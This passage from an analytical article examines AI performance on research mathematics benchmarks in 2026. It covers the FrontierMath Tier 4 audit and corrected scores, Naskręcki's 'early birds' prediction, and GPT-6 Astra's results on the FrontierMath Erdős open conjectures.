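The same $1,888 would have paid for 52 direct attempts at every problem. Those attempts might well have included correct solutions to more than seven problems, but the user would have had to sort through 520 proofs, which would take about 800 working days at the June referees' pace. ProofCouncil gives the user one proof per problem, already checked and revised. That is good value if it saves an expert several days of work, but not if a program can check the answers at almost no cost.

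Spending more does not guarantee a better result. First Proof reports that a system built on Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, cost about $2,000 and that every solution it submitted contained major errors. Anthropic's system, Siege, left some problems unanswered, but it used a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, according to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026). Siege therefore provides little evidence about whether withholding answers would have helped Astra.

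Ten problems are also too few to measure ProofCouncil's advantage precisely, since it solved only two more than Astra. Even if ProofCouncil solved every problem Astra did, they would differ on only two problems, and with two equally good systems, the same one would solve both half the time. But the June results also favour ProofCouncil, which solved six of the nine problems it completed, while GPT-5.5 Pro, asked directly, solved four of the same nine. ProofCouncil cost about $350 per problem and the direct query about $12.

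## What happened after March 2026

In a post that Garry's List reproduces, Naskręcki wrote that the single success in eleven runs showed "how fragile" language models' reasoning still was. He said that solving a very hard problem might mark the limit of a model's ability, not something it could do in every run. But he also called such successes "early birds" and said that, in his experience, they come before a radical change in quality.

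The first conclusion is about GPT-5.4, so it holds regardless of what later models can do. The second is a prediction, and good evidence for it appeared within six months. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had solved almost every Tier 4 problem in a single run. But Epoch AI had corrected much of the benchmark in the meantime, which accounts for some of the rise in scores.

### The audit

According to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), the audit began after OpenAI found more errors in FrontierMath than expected while testing its models. Epoch AI had GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 look for suspicious problems, and mathematicians then checked the problems one by one.

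On 11 May, Epoch AI announced that the AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. Version 2 of the benchmark, which Epoch AI released on 12 June, addressed errors in 147 of the 350 problems, or 42%.

| | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Problems after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
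| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

Epoch AI removed 14% of the Tier 4 problems and less than 2% of the others, even though errors were slightly less common in Tier 4. Epoch AI does not explain the difference, but research-level problems may be harder to repair because few people besides the author can work out the right answer.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". A small error can be critical because the grading program accepts only one answer. If an author misses one case in a count, the answer key is off by one and the program rejects every correct submission.

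Epoch AI had already found two faulty Tier 4 problems in January. One had an error in its grading program, so Epoch AI regraded the old submissions and marked the problem as solved for GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and three settings of GPT-5.2. The other problem was misstated. Epoch AI corrected the text and retested every model that had scored above 10% on the tier. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and one setting of GPT-5.2 solved it.

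Such errors lower the scores of strong models more than those of weak models, which would have failed most of the problems anyway. On the old version of Tier 4, a model that made no mistakes might have scored only about 60%.

### Scores on the corrected problems

Two of the 43 remaining Tier 4 problems are public, so the scores now cover 41 private problems. The table shows the record at several dates. The number of problems for version 2 is calculated from the percentages.

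| Date | Model | Version | Solved in one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 1 | 6 of 48 (13%) |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 1 | 15 of 48 (31%) |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 1 | 18 of 48 (38%) |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 36 of 41 (88%) |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 40 of 41 (98%) |

Epoch AI tested GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the usual scaffold at maximum reasoning effort, and GPT-5.5 scored about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, had scored below 10% on the tier at the start of the year.

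In August 2025, Naskręcki expected AI to take two to three years to solve most of the benchmark, but it solved most of the corrected version in less than ten months.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score as 97.6%, or 40 of 41 problems. OpenAI reports each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort, which may slightly overstate the model's ability. If OpenAI had tried five levels, a model that solves 95% of the problems on average could easily have reached 98% at one of them.

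GPT-6 Astra also solved the one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, so every problem has now been solved at least once, fourteen months after the tier's launch. This is much weaker than a score of 100% because, as 量子位 points out, GPT-6 Astra could solve the last unsolved problem and still miss one that another model had already solved.

The last problem was by Jay Pantone, who had found unintended numerical shortcuts in earlier AI solutions to his problems. He said this solution was quite close to his own. Models first solved problems on the tier in 2025. They had solved only three in all, and those solutions were less convincing because they relied on assumptions that were correct but not properly justified.

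### How much of the rise was real?

The record scores of 38% and 88%, three months apart, come from different sets of problems, so they can't be compared directly. Epoch AI says that models scored higher across the board on version 2, while their ranking stayed similar.

The effect could be large for GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 18 of the 48 old problems, or 38%. If Epoch AI removed seven that it had failed, its score would rise to 44%. If it had also failed all twelve of the corrected problems, and only because of the errors, its score could rise to 30 of 41, or 73%. The true effect is probably in between.

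But the audit can't explain the whole rise. By March, models had solved 20 of the 48 private problems at least once, which left 28 unsolved. Even if all seven removed problems and all twelve corrected ones were among those 28, nine unsolved problems would remain that the audit did not change. GPT-6 Astra missed only one problem in total, so it solved at least eight of the nine. GPT-5.4 had failed all nine in each of its ten additional runs.

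OpenAI has had the text and solutions of 28 of the original 48 problems, so one might suspect that its model had learned some of the answers. Anthropic has no such access. Claude Fable 5 missed five problems, so by the same reasoning it solved at least four that no model had solved in March and that the audit left unchanged. The real numbers are probably higher, because these minimums assume that every faulty problem was an unsolved one, which is unlikely.

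Naskręcki was therefore right that a large improvement was coming. But the results do not show that a rare success is a good sign of which problems will become easy. At least 21 of the 41 problems in version 2 had never been solved by March, in some cases because of errors, and GPT-6 Astra missed at most one of them. Whether a problem had been solved once or not at all made little difference six months after GPT-5.4's runs.

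Rare successes may still have predicted which problems would be solved *first*. Epoch AI could check whether a model from the months in between, such as GPT-5.5, did better on problems that GPT-5.4 had solved once or twice than on problems that GPT-5.4 had never solved.

### Was Naskręcki's problem solved again?

Epoch AI has published how many problems it corrected and removed, but not which ones, so it is not publicly known whether Naskręcki's was among them. In March, Naskręcki wrote that his problem would remain in the benchmark with the other 47 private ones, but that was before the audit, and seven of those 48 have since been removed.

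If Epoch AI had picked the seven problems it removed at random, Naskręcki's would have had a 15% chance of being among them. The actual risk was probably lower, because GPT-5.4 had reached the same answer as Naskręcki, which suggests that neither the wording nor the answer key was wrong.

If the problem is still in the benchmark, GPT-6 Astra very probably solved it in the run that produced its 98% score. The model missed one of the 41 problems in that run, and if it was equally likely to miss any of them, the chance that it missed this one is about 2%. That estimate may be too low, because the problem was harder than average for earlier models. But even if the model was five times as likely to miss this problem as any other, the chance would be only 11%.

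One more success would be only weak evidence of the new model's success rate on this problem, because a single successful run is compatible with any rate above 2.5%, by the method used for the eleven runs. The results on the other 40 problems are more informative. Suppose GPT-6 Astra had a success rate of only 1 in 11 on four of the problems, as GPT-5.4 did on Naskręcki's, and always solved the rest. Its chance of missing no more than one problem in a run would be about 0.3%, or 1.4% if OpenAI reported the best of five runs. So GPT-6 Astra can still have a success rate that low on at most a few Tier 4 problems.

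A change like this requires a large improvement in accuracy. In the rough model with seven equally difficult steps, GPT-5.4 would solve the problem once in eleven runs if it succeeded at each step 71% of the time. To solve it 95% of the time, an AI would need a 99.3% success rate at each step, cutting the failure rate per step from 29% to less than 1%.

Getting a correct answer also became cheaper, although the new model costs more per token. OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, so a run that used Epoch AI's full token limit would cost at most about $50. Eleven runs of GPT-5.4 could cost up to $165, and someone then had to find the correct answer among them.

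### Open problems at $300 each

The results were very different when Epoch AI tested GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark of 68 open conjectures. The model resolved two of them, or 3%.

The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose the conjectures from 652 unsolved problems on his website about Paul Erdős. He looked for the most interesting and apparently difficult ones, each important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model has to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. It has no internet access, but it can run programs and search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers.

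Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 resolved none. The gap between GPT-6 Astra and three of these models looks much smaller on Tier 4, where OpenAI gives scores of 83% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 88% for both Fable models.

The two conjectures that GPT-6 Astra resolved are substantial. One concerns how many colours are needed to colour the points of a network so that no two points joined by a line match. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a network could need infinitely many colours even if two colours were enough for every finite part of it after a few lines were deleted. GPT-6 Astra showed that if the permitted number of deletions grows slowly enough with the size of the part, three colours are always enough. This took 15 hours and cost $218. The other result, a proof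 about the prime factors of sums, took 16 hours and cost $247.

A third success narrowly missed the limit. The problem dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it perhaps his first serious one. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. Powers of two, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, have this property. The set 3, 5, 6 and 7 also has it, and its largest number is smaller. Erdős asked whether the largest of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra proved that the answer is no, since the largest number can be as small a fraction of 2ⁿ as we like if the set has enough numbers.

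That solution cost $405, so it does not count towards the score. The cost could get that high because OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, and Epoch AI's software calculated costs at a cheaper model's rates. The failed attempts actually cost between $545 and $572 each. With a spending limit at that level, the score would have been three out of 68 instead of two.

At $300 per attempt, the whole test costs about $20,000, or roughly $10,000 per conjecture resolved. Adamczewski and Bloom consider this a modest price for an important open problem. But a single attempt at a particular conjecture is unlikely to resolve it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) calls AI breakthroughs of this kind "real but still fairly uncommon".

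### Why the two scores differ so much

A tight budget is not the main reason, since $300 buys six million output tokens at OpenAI's prices, which is six times the limit for a run on Tier 4.

Some of the difference comes from the requirement to write the proof in Lean, since Tier 4 requires no proof. Writing a proof in Lean can take enormous effort. When an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem earlier in the year, the proof was 18 pages long, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

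The most important difference is probably how people chose the problems. Every Tier 4 problem had an author who already knew a solution, and Naskręcki's was 13 pages long. The Erdős conjectures were on the list because nobody had solved them, and mathematicians had worked on most of them for decades. Some may need ideas that do not exist yet, or a proof too long for any reasonable budget. AI had also solved some of the more approachable Erdős problems before Bloom made his selection. Having to give a proof does not by itself explain a score of 3%, because in October GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten First Proof problems, which require written proofs but are known to have short solutions.

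Models had near-perfect results on research-level problems with known solutions but did not repeat them on famous open problems in one attempt at a fixed budget. The comparison doesn't show that models fail whenever the answer is unknown.

### Results since September

AI has resolved many more open problems since then, but these results do not give a comparable success rate. In October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented a broad range of new results from an internal model. On 30 November, Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves 15 mathematical conjectures in 3 days* (2026) reported that a project called LuminaBench had used OpenAI's newer model to solve 15 open problems and had checked the proofs in Lean. Fifteen solutions would be a high success rate if the model had tried 20 problems, but a low one if it had tried 1,000.

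Mathematicians are also using AI much more. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that authors acknowledged using AI in 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and credited it with a substantial contribution to the research in 6%. Some of the increase may come from authors becoming more willing to mention it. A model can be useful even if it succeeds only occasionally, so these figures are better evidence of its value to researchers than of how often it is right.

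GPT-6 Astra proved two of the Erdős conjectures in only one of three tries each, much like the rare successes on Tier 4 in March. If Naskręcki's "early birds" pattern holds, later models should prove both reliably, but this will be hard to test because the proofs are now public and later models may have been trained on them. The 63 conjectures that GPT-6 Astra failed to resolve will be a fairer test while they remain open.
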